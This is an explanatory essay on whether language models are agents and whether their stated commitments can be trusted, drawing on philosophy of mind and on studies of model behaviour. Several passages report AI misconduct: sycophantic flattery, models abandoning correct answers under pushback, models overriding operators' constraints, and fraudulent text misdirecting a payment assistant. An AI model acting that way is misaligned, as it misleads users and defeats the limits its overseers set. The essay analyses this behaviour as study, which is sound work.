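# Whether language models without stable goals or beliefs are agents, and whether their stated commitments can be trusted

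## What the claim says and what its words mean

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do newer systems that write software or browse the web for users. Their output often includes opinions, professed values and promises. People often argue that these statements should not be taken at face value because a language model is not an agent. On this view, it is a statistical machine optimised for coherence, which produces text that fits what came before and has no lasting goals or beliefs. Most of the debate starts from a definition of an agent as a system that acts to achieve its goals based on its beliefs about the world. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether language models are agents in this sense, and about how much would follow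 if they were not.

Suppose a novelist asks an assistant for honest comments on a draft, and the reply includes the sentence "I will never flatter you." The next day she opens a new conversation and pastes in a weak chapter, and the assistant calls it a triumph by a rare talent. As a forecast of the assistant's behaviour, the sentence was false. Whether the assistant also broke a commitment depends on whether it made one. A commitment is an undertaking that binds its maker to a later action, or to standing by a claim. It therefore needs someone to make it, and views differ on whether anyone did here. To rely on a model's words, we only need to be able to predict from them what it will do. For trust in the fuller sense, it also matters who answers for those words when they prove false.

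The novelist is made up, but similar behaviour has been documented. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates two habits that are usually both called sycophancy: echoing a user's false claim, and heaping praise on the user whether or not the claim is right, which is what happened to the novelist. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) describes how assistants respond to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Human commenters often point out the poster's fault, while models of the GPT-4 class tend to gloss over it and offer empathy. Yet in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026), models confidently rate themselves as kind, careful and attentive. The paper compares these ratings with documented cases of sycophancy and of models overriding their operators' constraints. This comparison shows that the novelist's problem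 is real, but not how often self-descriptions mislead.

### How a language model produces text

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "The cat sat on the", the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, high for "mat" and very low for "banana". Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes the loop that turns these probabilities into text. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back into the network.

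Training sets the probabilities. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of existing text and adjust its weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) to lower a quantity called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_i$ is the token that actually comes next in the training text, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses the example "Elephants don't play", followed by "chess" in the training text. If the model gives "chess" a probability of 0.01, that token adds about 4.6 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At 0.9 it adds about 0.1. An algorithm works backwards through the network, slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over trillions of words.

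Picking a token from the probabilities is a separate step, called sampling. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to spinning a roulette wheel on which each token has a slot as wide as its probability. Operators can alter the wheel by always taking the most probable token, limiting the draw to the top few, or changing a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose, to simplify, that a single token decides whether the reply to the novelist's chapter opens soberly (70%) or with gushing praise (30%). At a temperature of 1, three in ten conversations will open with praise. With the same weights, that share falls to about 16% at a temperature of 0.5, and to zero if the software always takes the most probable token.

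A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next words, including the conversation so far. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so a conversation doesn't change them. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. As an experiment, they suggest asking a chatbot to think of a number and keep it secret. The chatbot has no stored number unless the number is in its context.

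In the novelist's case, the promise was in Monday's context but not in Tuesday's. It could have influenced Tuesday's reply only if somebody had provided a way to carry it over, such as a memory feature that copies notes between conversations, or a later round of training on the transcript. Otherwise, the promise could at most describe a disposition already in the weights.

Developers now build such routes. Barandiaran and Almendros list the additions that turn a chatbot into what the industry calls an agent: extended memory, prompts that make the model write out a plan or check its own output, access to tools such as a browser or a programming console, and exchanges with other models. The underlying network works as before, but its context receives different inputs and its output can have more effects.

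A memory feature might carry Monday's promise to the novelist into Tuesday, along with facts about her that make the promise harder to keep. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages designed to draw out agreement when the user needed correcting. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, while a long stretch of generic analytical text lowered it slightly. The study measured agreement rather than praise, so it bears only indirectly on whether a model would flatter the novelist.

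### What "optimised for coherence" leaves out

Pretraining fits the slogan best, but only loosely. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Human writing is mostly coherent, so a model that predicts it well will mostly produce coherent text as a by-product. But where the training text contains a rambling forum post, the model that predicts the rambling gets the lowest loss.

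Post-training, the training that follows the prediction stage, optimises something else. Developers usually begin with examples of prompts and good replies, and at that point the aim is still to match a given text. Then comes reinforcement learning. The model generates whole replies, a person or a program scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. In its simplest form, the quantity to maximise is

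$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a reply sampled from the model, and $r$ is the score, so that $J$ is the average score. The score can come from human raters, from a second model that has learned to imitate raters or to apply written principles, or from a check on whether a piece of mathematics or code is correct. Coherence appears nowhere in the formula. An incoherent reply will usually score badly, but so will a perfectly coherent one that fails the task.

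The difference between the training stages matters for arguments based on how models work. Keshet (2026) writes in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that sampling plays no part in training and enters only when the finished model is in use. This is true of pretraining, where the model always continues someone else's text, but not of reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own samples and uses the scores to change its weights.

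Training then makes models behave in the ways the score rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the emphasised versions produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the suppressed ones. The researchers had picked values likely to produce the effect and used only one small model, so the experiment shows that grading instructions can cause the effect but gives little evidence of its size in commercial assistants. Human ratings seem to contribute less to inappropriate agreement than people often suppose. In three public datasets of human preferences, raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest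 where agreement was appropriate.

Flattery is poor evidence for the coherence slogan, because a sober critique of the chapter would have fitted the conversation just as well as the gushing one. If training caused the flattery, the more likely reason is that a scoring rule rewarded it.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call the step from "developers trained it to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens" the redescription fallacy. The step ignores post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete account of what the system does. Similarly, natural selection shaped birds for reproductive success, but "it reproduces" doesn't describe what a bird is doing when it navigates by the stars. Avoiding the fallacy doesn't show that models have goals or beliefs. To find out, researchers have to examine the trained model.

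### Three meanings of coherence

"Coherence" can mean three things. Local coherence is the fit of each stretch of text with the text just before it. Rational consistency is having beliefs and preferences that do not contradict one another, as logic, probability theory and decision theory require. Stability is holding the same beliefs, values or goals however a prompt is worded, across conversations and over time.

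Suppose a manager asks an assistant how likely a product is to launch on time. It answers 70% and gives sensible reasons. A few questions later she asks how likely the launch is to be late, and it answers 45%, again with sensible reasons. The next day, in a new conversation with the same facts, it puts the chance of an on-time launch at 40%. Each reply is locally coherent, in that it reads well and answers her question. But the first two answers add up to 115%, and the probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 100%. The estimate for an on-time launch also fell from 70% to 40% without any new information.

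Stability and rationality can also occur separately. An assistant that answered 70% and 45% every day would be stable but irrational, while one that settled on a new but consistent set of figures each morning would be rational within a conversation but unstable across them. Change counts against a system only when there is no reason for it. A forecaster who drops from 70% to 40% on hearing that a supplier has gone bankrupt is responding properly to new evidence.

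*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports tests on medical and mathematical queries in which, in 14.7% of cases, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. A bare "I think that's wrong" is weak evidence about arithmetic, but an apology and a new answer naturally follow it in conversation. Switching answers is therefore locally coherent, even though it makes the model's answers less stable.

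People who call a model "optimised for coherence" nearly always mean local coherence. Promises require stability, and most theories of belief and desire require some mixture of stability and rational consistency. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions depends largely on whether their outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but the overall evidence inconclusive.

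### From the mechanism to the mind

Many people think that the way a language model works is enough to show that it has no beliefs or desires. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who called a language model "just a statistical algorithm" that does not think. Shevlin classes this as a "mindless machines" view, on which talk of a model's beliefs or desires is both false and inappropriate.

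Shevlin answers the objection that a model only multiplies matrices by citing the cognitive scientist David Marr, who held that almost any complex information-processing system can be described at several levels. For the human sense of temperature, one can describe its purpose (telling whether it is too hot or too cold), its procedure (comparing the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells), or the nerves that carry out the procedure. None of these descriptions makes the others redundant, and none shows that people don't feel cold. By the same reasoning, the fact that a model multiplies matrices doesn't settle whether it also believes that a launch will slip. Shevlin acknowledges that this reply sets aside consciousness and whether a model's states are really about anything. Someone who denies that models have minds on those grounds can still accept everything Marr says about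 levels.

A second group of views lets people speak of a model's beliefs as they speak of Hamlet's. Shevlin calls this "mere roleplay" and develops it by strengthening a suggestion by Murray Shanahan and colleagues that role play is a useful way to understand chatbots. The view fits an episode at Anthropic, where a copy of the company's model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a vending business in the office and announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. The system had no way to do this. But in a theatre, the actor's own intentions explain what the character does. If nobody is playing the part, something else has to explain why the fiction predicts the model's behaviour so well. Patterns combined from human writing might be a sufficient explanation for early models, but Shevlin doubts that they are for assistants with steady personalities that take in new information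 and cooperate on tasks.

Shevlin leans towards treating models as "minimal cognitive agents", which have beliefs, desires and intentions to some degree, but perhaps little else. Many of the beliefs would be short-lived, confined to one context or, in a product with memory, to one user's account. Shevlin points out that people have short-lived beliefs too, such as where they left their glasses. This comparison supports the claim that models have beliefs reasonably well, but it gives much less support to their promises, because a promise that lasts such a short time is of little use.

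Even on this more favorable view, a model's statements about itself are weak evidence. Human writing is full of people reporting their feelings and intentions, so a model trained on it would produce such reports whether or not it had any feelings or intentions. Shevlin considers this objection more serious than the one about algorithms, and it applies to "I will never flatter you" as much as to "I am happy today".

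### What counts as an agent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, philosophers usually start by defining an agent as a being that can act intentionally, which typically means acting for reasons. A woman who turns on the light because she wants to read, and believes that the switch works, acts on a desire and a belief. If she also alerts a burglar, she does so unintentionally. On the standard theory, the desire and the belief must cause the movement in the right way. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but not in the right way, so he has not acted. How hard it is to meet this definition depends on what it takes to have a belief. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best explains what it does, so they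 may count language models as agents fairly easily. Realists require internal states that represent the world and drive the behaviour.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung places systems on five dimensions of agency instead of classifying them simply as agents or non-agents. The right-hand column gives Dung's remarks on language models without added tools.

| Dimension | What it measures | A plain language model |
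|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Aiming for certain states in many situations, despite disturbances | Minimal: the goal of accurate text prediction best predicts a base model's behaviour |
| Autonomy | Starting activity unprompted; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Inactive until someone supplies a prompt |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a go-between | None: it gives text to a person, who then acts |
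| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal | Severely limited if nothing carries over between dialogues |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons so as to endorse or revise them | No score |

Dung holds that a system without any goal-directedness is not an agent, whatever else it can do. Tools and memory make the most difference to autonomy and efficacy. A model that starts up on a schedule, reads incoming mail and pays invoices doesn't need anyone to prompt it each time or carry out its decisions, so the low scores for bare chatbots don't apply to it. The top row also needs care, because text prediction may be the right goal to ascribe to a base model but is no longer the obvious candidate after post-training on ratings or task success.

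Dung draws on the philosopher Patrick Butlin for the planning dimension. Butlin ties agency to a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which means that a system selects an output because it helps to reach a goal some steps later. Millière and Buckner judge that many systems built on language models arguably meet this standard. They add that most of these systems still lack desires in a fuller sense, because designers specify the goals and the systems do not develop a unified set of values of their own.

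Barandiaran and Almendros define an agent differently, as something that produces and sustains itself, gets its norms from that process, and is the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar qualifies. It builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it and poison bad because it can fall apart, and it steers accordingly. A hospital patient also gets what is good for her, but the nurse provides it, so it isn't the patient's action. They argue that a language model does not sustain itself and is trained on a loss function that someone else wrote, instead of having norms of its own. They accept that it is partly the source of its own activity, since its output feeds back into its context. This definition is harder for a language model to meet than one based on acting on beliefs and desires, but easier for a bacterium. Because the two definitions test for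 different things, a person could consistently hold that a model acts for reasons and has no norms of its own.

The most demanding definition of agency concerns promises. Keshet calls it commitment-bearing agency, and it has two requirements. The first is intrinsic intentionality, meaning that a system's states are about something for the system itself. A thermometer lacks this because its reading of 22°C means something only to the people who look at it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. The second is the capacity to take one's actions as one's own and answer for them. Someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure isn't answerable for the harm, whereas someone who makes a promise can later see that she has kept or broken it, and can own up to it or disown it. Michael Bratman's account of full-blown agency, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia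 of Philosophy, is similar. It rests on policies that help to unify a person over time and let her endorse or reject her own motives.

Keshet argues that language models meet neither requirement. If so, the assistant broke no commitment on Tuesday, because it wasn't an agent that could make one on Monday. If someone turned the temperature down until the praise disappeared, "I will never flatter you" would be an accurate forecast but still not a promise. Keshet holds that when the forecast is false, responsibility lies with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the system.

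## The view that language models are not agents

Keshet concludes that, in the case of the novelist's assistant, nobody made a promise on Monday. Other philosophers and computer scientists also deny that language models are agents, whether because a model has no stake in its own survival, because its purposes belong to the people who build and use it, or because it isn't stable enough to count as one thing over time. These differences matter in practice because engineers could repair some of the alleged defects in the next product, while others might remain unless somebody built something much more like an organism.

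### When to say that a machine "believes"

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) contains early versions of some of these arguments, presented as advice about vocabulary. Shanahan compares two conversations. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong, so she asks a simple chatbot, which gives the same answer. Alice might then say that both of them knew. But Bob understood that Alice was asking him something, had some idea what she wanted to know, and meant to tell her. If she had doubted him, he could have looked it up, asked somebody else or argued the point.

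The model inside a chatbot predicts likely next words, and knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan illustrates the difference with a nursery rhyme. A person can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" is not a fact that anyone can know.

Shanahan distinguishes this bare model from the whole product around it. He argues that crediting the bare model with beliefs is a category mistake, since it has nothing to check its words against. He thinks it makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but that a simple chatbot has none, because having beliefs about the world requires being able to update them in light of evidence from it.

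Shanahan grants that talk of beliefs becomes more compelling if a system regularly consults a reliable website and corrects its stored facts. Such talk would also be less problematic for a system that guessed what a picture showed, checked the guess with a person, and retrained itself to stop making false statements. Most image systems of the time instead relied on correlations between text and images, so one that reported a dog might have been reacting to a kennel. Shanahan was also cautious about SayCan, a robot system in which a language model proposed steps for cleaning up a spill, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which steps were feasible. This gave the model's words some connection with the world, but the system used language only to take instructions and describe a small set of actions.

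These allowances now cover far more than they did in 2022. A coding assistant that runs a program, reads the error message and drops its first theory of the bug has revised a claim in light of evidence. If that ability is what matters, such a system has at least short-lived beliefs about the program. But Shanahan also stressed that Alice checks facts as a member of a community of speakers who share a world and an evolutionary history, and no tool can supply that. He didn't specify in the 2022 paper how much weight to give each of these two considerations, so people can reasonably cite it on either side of arguments about today's systems.

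In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the view that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. Shanahan regrets some of the earlier wording and prefers to ask how people use words such as "belief", and how they should use them.

The worry about vocabulary still applies, partly because researchers have given mental words new technical senses. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes a sense of "introspection" in which a model is introspective if it can report facts about its own outputs that a stronger model cannot work out, even with access to the first model's training data. This definition is precise and useful for measurement, but a reader who sees "introspection" in a headline will assume the word means much more.

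### Whether a model owns what it writes

Shanahan leaves room for a future system with beliefs in the full sense. Keshet aims at a more general conclusion. The argument covers systems that learn by predicting tokens and produce output by sampling, including models that process images and models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It has five steps:

1. Only a commitment-bearing agent can be morally responsible.
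2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality (states that mean something to the agent itself) and the capacity to take its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems built on transformers, the network design behind most language models, have neither of the capacities in step 2.
5. It is therefore a mistake to hold these systems morally responsible.

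Someone who thinks models are agents could accept the first three steps, which concern people as much as machines. The third step bases free will on authorship rather than unpredictability. A woman who weighs two job offers and takes the one she judges better acts freely, even if her friends could have predicted her choice.

Keshet's claim that sampling is not choosing follows from this. A model may give different answers to the same question, which can look like choosing between alternatives, but a random draw makes an answer unpredictable without making it a choice. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether models choose. If a model chooses anything, it does so before the draw, in the computation that sets the probabilities. For example, if an engineer asks whether a design for a footbridge is safe, the model might write several pages of load calculations, find that one cable is too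 thin, and then give the word "unsafe" a probability of 0.99, so that the draw has almost no effect on the verdict. To show that the model didn't choose its answer, Keshet has to show that nothing in those pages amounted to weighing reasons.

Keshet's argument for this is that written-out reasoning comes from the same mechanism as all the model's other text. A system that generates several solutions and keeps one typically chooses it because it is likely, agrees with the others, or does well on somebody else's scoring rule. Keshet holds that none of this involves recognising a reason as a reason.

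The best reply is that this argument commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they point out that a piano is a collection of hammers striking strings and still produces harmony, and that brain activity is a collection of neural firings and still produces thought. Describing a model in terms of probabilities likewise doesn't rule out describing it in terms of reasons. A critic would need evidence that a system of this kind could not weigh reasons. Whether any model does weigh them is a separate question.

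Keshet considers several objections, including one from compatibilists, who hold that an action can be free even if ordinary causes produced it, so long as they worked through something that responds to reasons. A travel assistant could be tested for this responsiveness. If a customer tells it that she uses a wheelchair, it should drop the hotel with no lift. If she then explains that the wheelchair belongs to a friend who has cancelled, it should put the hotel back. Keshet accepts the compatibilist standard but argues that models fail it, because they do not recognise reasons as such or endorse their outputs as commitments. Passing the hotel test would presumably not change that verdict, because the test cannot show that the system has a standpoint from which the reason matters to it, which Keshet thinks models lack.

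Another objection comes from functionalists, who think that a state is a belief or an intention because of what it does inside a system, whatever the system is made of. Keshet answers that two systems can match in their inputs and outputs without their states being meaningful to them. This is a good answer to someone who looks only at behaviour, but functionalists care about what happens between input and output. Keshet adds that no functional organisation is enough without intrinsic significance, which is the claim functionalists dispute.

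The argument therefore depends mainly on whether a model's states can mean anything to the model. Keshet draws on the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad to argue that symbols learned only from other symbols cannot mean anything to the system that learns them. Barandiaran and Almendros also think that a model's words have only borrowed meaning, which comes first from the people who wrote the training text. But they add that the model's written reasoning, unlike a thermometer's readings, then shapes what it produces next.

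Keshet answers the objection that models can produce sophisticated moral arguments by pointing to the models' inconsistency. Keshet says that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, without any capacity to reconcile the two. This is weak evidence, because a student in a debating club also argues opposite sides on successive evenings. The model also had only one of the two texts in its context each time, so it had no opportunity to reconcile them. A fairer test would show the model both passages and ask which it stands by.

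The same caution applies to failures in general. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what somebody manages on a given occasion. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Its mistake is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. Keshet cites errors by image-reading models, which often rely on text when they should be using the picture, as evidence that the models' words still lack a proper connection with the world. Some of these errors may be evidence of that, but others may be closer to the strawberry case, and a list of failures isn't enough to tell which are which.

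### Norms of its own

Barandiaran and Almendros give a more concrete account of what it takes for something to matter to a system. Their definition of an agent, which the bacterium meets, has three conditions: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry.

To be an individual, a system must sustain itself and so distinguish itself from its surroundings. With a chatbot, it is hard even to say what the individual would be. It might be the text passing through, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which is unaffected by whether it is processing a prompt. None of these sustains itself, so a language model does not meet the requirement.

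Normativity requires a system's standards to come from that self-maintenance, and a language model fails this condition too, because it won't break down if it performs badly. As a sign of this, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a model can often find its mistakes when asked to review its work, yet doesn't notice them while making them. This evidence is weaker now because, as they describe, developers reward models for good reasoning steps and build self-evaluation into them. A model trained in this way can stop halfway through a calculation and redo it without being asked. Barandiaran and Almendros could still reply that detecting an error isn't the same as being concerned about it. On their account, the model's behaviour has the structure of purposeful activity because the model learned from text by people who had purposes, and later training keeps that behaviour within bounds that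 people find acceptable.

On this view, language models partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry, which requires a system to be the source of its interactions with its environment. A bare model reacts to a prompt, but a model with memory and tools can use its own output to change the conditions that shape its later behavior. Adding memory and tools therefore helps chatbots meet this condition but not the other two.

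Barandiaran and Almendros build their definition around bacteria, but it doesn't exclude computers from the start, because they don't confine self-maintenance to metabolism. Habits can also sustain themselves. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a paragraph right, and that struggle maintains the identity her standards come from. A machine could more easily meet this version of the requirement, at least in principle. A deployed language model doesn't meet it, because its activity doesn't change its weights. A system that kept learning from what it did, so that its present conduct shaped its later dispositions, would come closer. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that changes to the architecture could bring machines closer to living action, though they suspect that machines may never meet some requirements, such as having a living material body.

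A more awkward objection comes from biology. *Biological agency* argues that it is theoretically unsound to claim that organisms have a capacity for self-determining activity that neither physiology, development nor natural selection can explain. Barandiaran and Almendros could keep their definition without making that claim, but their contrast with machines would then be weaker. Natural selection shaped the bacterium to swim towards sugar, and the bacterium did not choose this any more than a model chooses its loss function. The bacterium still differs from a model in that it dies if it steers badly. This difference may well be the right place to look for welfare, or for what is good for a thing, but it is less clear why it should determine whether the thing acts for reasons.

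Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models easily count as agents on another influential theory, which defines minds by how they process representations of the world. Their conclusion therefore depends on the case for their own theory of mind. They call a chatbot an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can hold a conversation and carry out long sequences of tasks without purposes of its own. They criticise people who dismiss language models as mere statistics for overlooking how much change such a machine can bring about.

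### Borrowed purposes

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) also finds a deep difference between organisms and machines, but does not think it must be permanent. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, he grants that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But people impose these purposes from outside, while living things have purposes of their own. Shea thinks this holds even when an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers wanted. A satellite navigation system with a corrupted map may direct every driver to the wrong town without acquiring a purpose of its own.

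The philosopher Tom Cochrane makes a similar argument in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). AI agents can develop complex and unexpected sub-goals while completing a task, but Cochrane holds that these are meaningless apart from the aims that humans set. A footballer runs past a defender to score, and getting a ball across a line counts as scoring only because people are playing football. Without the larger goal, the run is mere activity. Cochrane thinks living things can generate their own larger goals because their minds develop out of the processes that keep their bodies alive.

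The critics can accept that employees and soldiers are agents even though they follow orders, because these people have purposes of their own. A soldier who holds a bridge under orders, in a war she had no part in starting, may obey out of loyalty, for a wage or to stay out of prison, and she can also refuse. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a being with its own norms can adopt other people's and can also revolt against them. The critics claim that a model follows orders without having any purposes or norms of its own.

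The example of a sheepdog counts against the simple argument that a model can't have goals of its own because humans gave it the ones it has. Breeders selected the dog's ancestors for herding and a farmer then trained it, much as a model gets its purpose from training and then from a prompt. Yet the dog plainly wants to herd, and will try to round up ducks or children when no farmer is watching. Many people's ambitions also came from their parents. An outside origin therefore isn't enough to make a purpose borrowed, and the difference must lie in how the dog works now. Shea's view is consistent with this, because it locates the difference in how purposes arise in nature together with goal-directed behaviour.

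If the difference lies in how a system works, it could disappear. Shea says that purposes of one's own do not depend on being made of living matter, that AI systems could develop towards having them, and that there are already "tiny hints" of this. Developers could instead make AI systems into ever more powerful tools while living things remain the only source of purposes, which Shea sees as an opportunity.

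It will be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system has started to change in this way. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes that researchers intervene on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal, or only appears to have a goal. A positive result would be strong evidence that a goal guides the system, but it wouldn't show whose goal it was, because a thermostat also stores a target temperature that its owner chose.

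For many uses of the word "agent", it wouldn't matter whether a system's purposes are its own. Chai and Railton (2026) describe agency as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and say that AI systems may exercise it to some degree. An assistant that finds and books the cheapest flight has acted in this sense, although it has no wish to travel. Ownership of the purpose matters more when someone asks what reasons a speaker has to keep a commitment. A human editor who says "I will never flatter you" may have a reputation to protect and a dislike of bad prose. If Shea is right, an assistant that says the same has only the aims that its developer trained into it and its operator wrote into its instructions. Either company could have chosen different aims, and might change them later.

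### Whether memory makes a lasting agent

Unlike these arguments, the one Perrier and Bennett (2025) make in *Position* depends on how reliably a model behaves. They argue that systems that add memory, tools and planning software to a language model have trouble meeting the conditions that any agent must meet, whichever theory of agency one prefers. An observer must be able to tell the agent apart from its surroundings, follow it through a single session, recognise it in another session, and describe it without contradiction.

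They attribute the problem to four properties of the language model at the centre of the system. The model keeps no record of one exchange when it handles the next. The same prompt can produce different outputs, and small changes in wording can lead to large changes in behaviour. Everything reaches the model as text, including the description of its own role, so misleading text can change how the system represents its situation. Such text could also change an assistant's identity, which, unlike a person's, may consist of little more than a description in its context.

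Perrier and Bennett go through the usual remedies and find that each one helps without removing the underlying problem.

| Addition | What it improves | What remains, according to Perrier and Bennett |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation in the context | Later replies fit earlier ones | Whoever trims or summarises the history decides what persists |
| External memory | Information survives between sessions | The model itself does not change, and its output can still contradict the record |
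| Tools | Fixed formats and logs make actions more predictable and easier to trace | The same instruction can trigger a different action in another context, and hostile text can misdirect the system |
| Planning software | Reasoning becomes more systematic | A single contradictory token can unravel a plan |

Suppose a company's assistant pays invoices and has a note in its memory never to pay more than £5,000 without asking the finance director. If the software retrieves the note, the assistant won't forget the rule. But a supplier may send an email saying that the director has already approved the payment. Whether the assistant follows the note then depends on the model's dispositions and perhaps on the wording of the email. The company could instead put the limit into the payment software, which would refuse the transfer whatever the assistant wrote. For many purposes that would be enough,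 because the whole system would be reliable on this point even though the assistant would be no more steadfast.

Memory matters more under some definitions of agency than under others. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, define agents as systems whose actions and goals are always influenced by their accessible history, the range of behaviour they can adapt, and their environment. An assistant that consults its past before every decision meets the history requirement fairly well, but one that uses an old note only when a search happens to find it does not, because its history doesn't always influence its actions and goals.

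Humans forget, contradict themselves and fall for fraudulent emails, and corporations change their staff and policies, but people still call them agents. Perrier and Bennett answer that a human being persists however anyone describes her, and that a corporation persists because of stable legal practices. The corporation example supports their opponents more than they acknowledge. A corporation has no body or brain, and its identity depends on records, rules and people beyond any one employee. If that can be enough, an AI system with secure records, a fixed identity and an operator legally required to maintain both could persist in the same way. The language model would be one component of that system, as a clerk is one component of a bank. Perrier and Bennett can fairly say that few deployed systems have anything so dependable, but that is a criticism of how companies build and run these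 systems, and better institutions could fix the problem.

They accept that the extent of the problem is largely an empirical question, and that future models may carry a lasting internal state. They also conjecture that a system becomes less versatile as it becomes more stable, because the same openness to context that lets a model take on almost any task also lets context change the model. This is plausible for the extremes, but they don't measure how much versatility a system loses for a given gain in stability. Whether or not the conjecture holds, they recommend that developers measure how well a system keeps its identity and agent-like properties before, during and after deployment, instead of assuming that it behaves like a normal agent.

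### What perfect stability would change

Most of Perrier and Bennett's objection would not apply to a model that gave the same answer however anyone worded the question, never lost a record, and followed every policy it announced. Such a model would still learn about the world through text, but text could not turn it into something else.

Making a language model more stable would not affect Keshet's main argument, although the example of the two speeches about promises would no longer apply. A thermometer that has read correctly for fifty years still doesn't mean anything by "22°C". Barandiaran and Almendros would point out that the stable model has nothing at stake in its own conduct, and Shea would point out that it consistently pursues other people's purposes. The result of Shanahan's test would depend on the kind of stability the model had. A model that kept its answers despite contrary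 evidence would be a worse candidate for having beliefs than today's coding assistants.

Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents also need ways to stop their goals from undermining one another, a point these objections leave out. A guest at a party wants both to eat and to impress her friends. If she holds back from the buffet at one moment to look refined, and piles up her plate the next, she may end up hungry and embarrassed. To achieve either goal, she has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way. Shea adds that substantial incoherence is normal in humans, and that systems need such mechanisms more as they pursue goals in more complex ways. On this account, a model can have real internal goals and still be less of an agent because it lacks these mechanisms.

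An experiment in which a model contradicts itself is therefore evidence about the model's coherence and persistence, and a good reason not to rely on it. The result barely supports the claims that the model's words mean nothing to it or that its purposes belong to someone else, and perfect consistency would barely count against them.

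## The view that behaviour is enough for beliefs and goals

Interpretationists hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that beliefs and desires best explain and predict. They reject the view, shared by Keshet, Shea, and Barandiaran and Almendros, that a system could behave impeccably and still lack something an agent needs. If interpretationists are right, a model's consistency matters far more than it does to these critics, because a system whose behaviour fits no stable set of beliefs and desires doesn't have any.

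### Belief and desire as a pair

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by assuming it has beliefs and desires. A woman playing against a chess computer can't follow its calculations, so she assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. When she attacks its queen, she expects it to move the queen, and she is usually right. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires, and that no further fact is needed.

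Donald Davidson reached a similar view by asking how we could understand a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language. We would have to assume that most of what she says is true, because otherwise we couldn't match her sentences to the world. Davidson concluded that a believer can be wrong about some things only if she is right about a great deal. On this view, an assistant that sometimes invents a book title can have beliefs about books, but one whose claims about books were right or wrong at random would have none.

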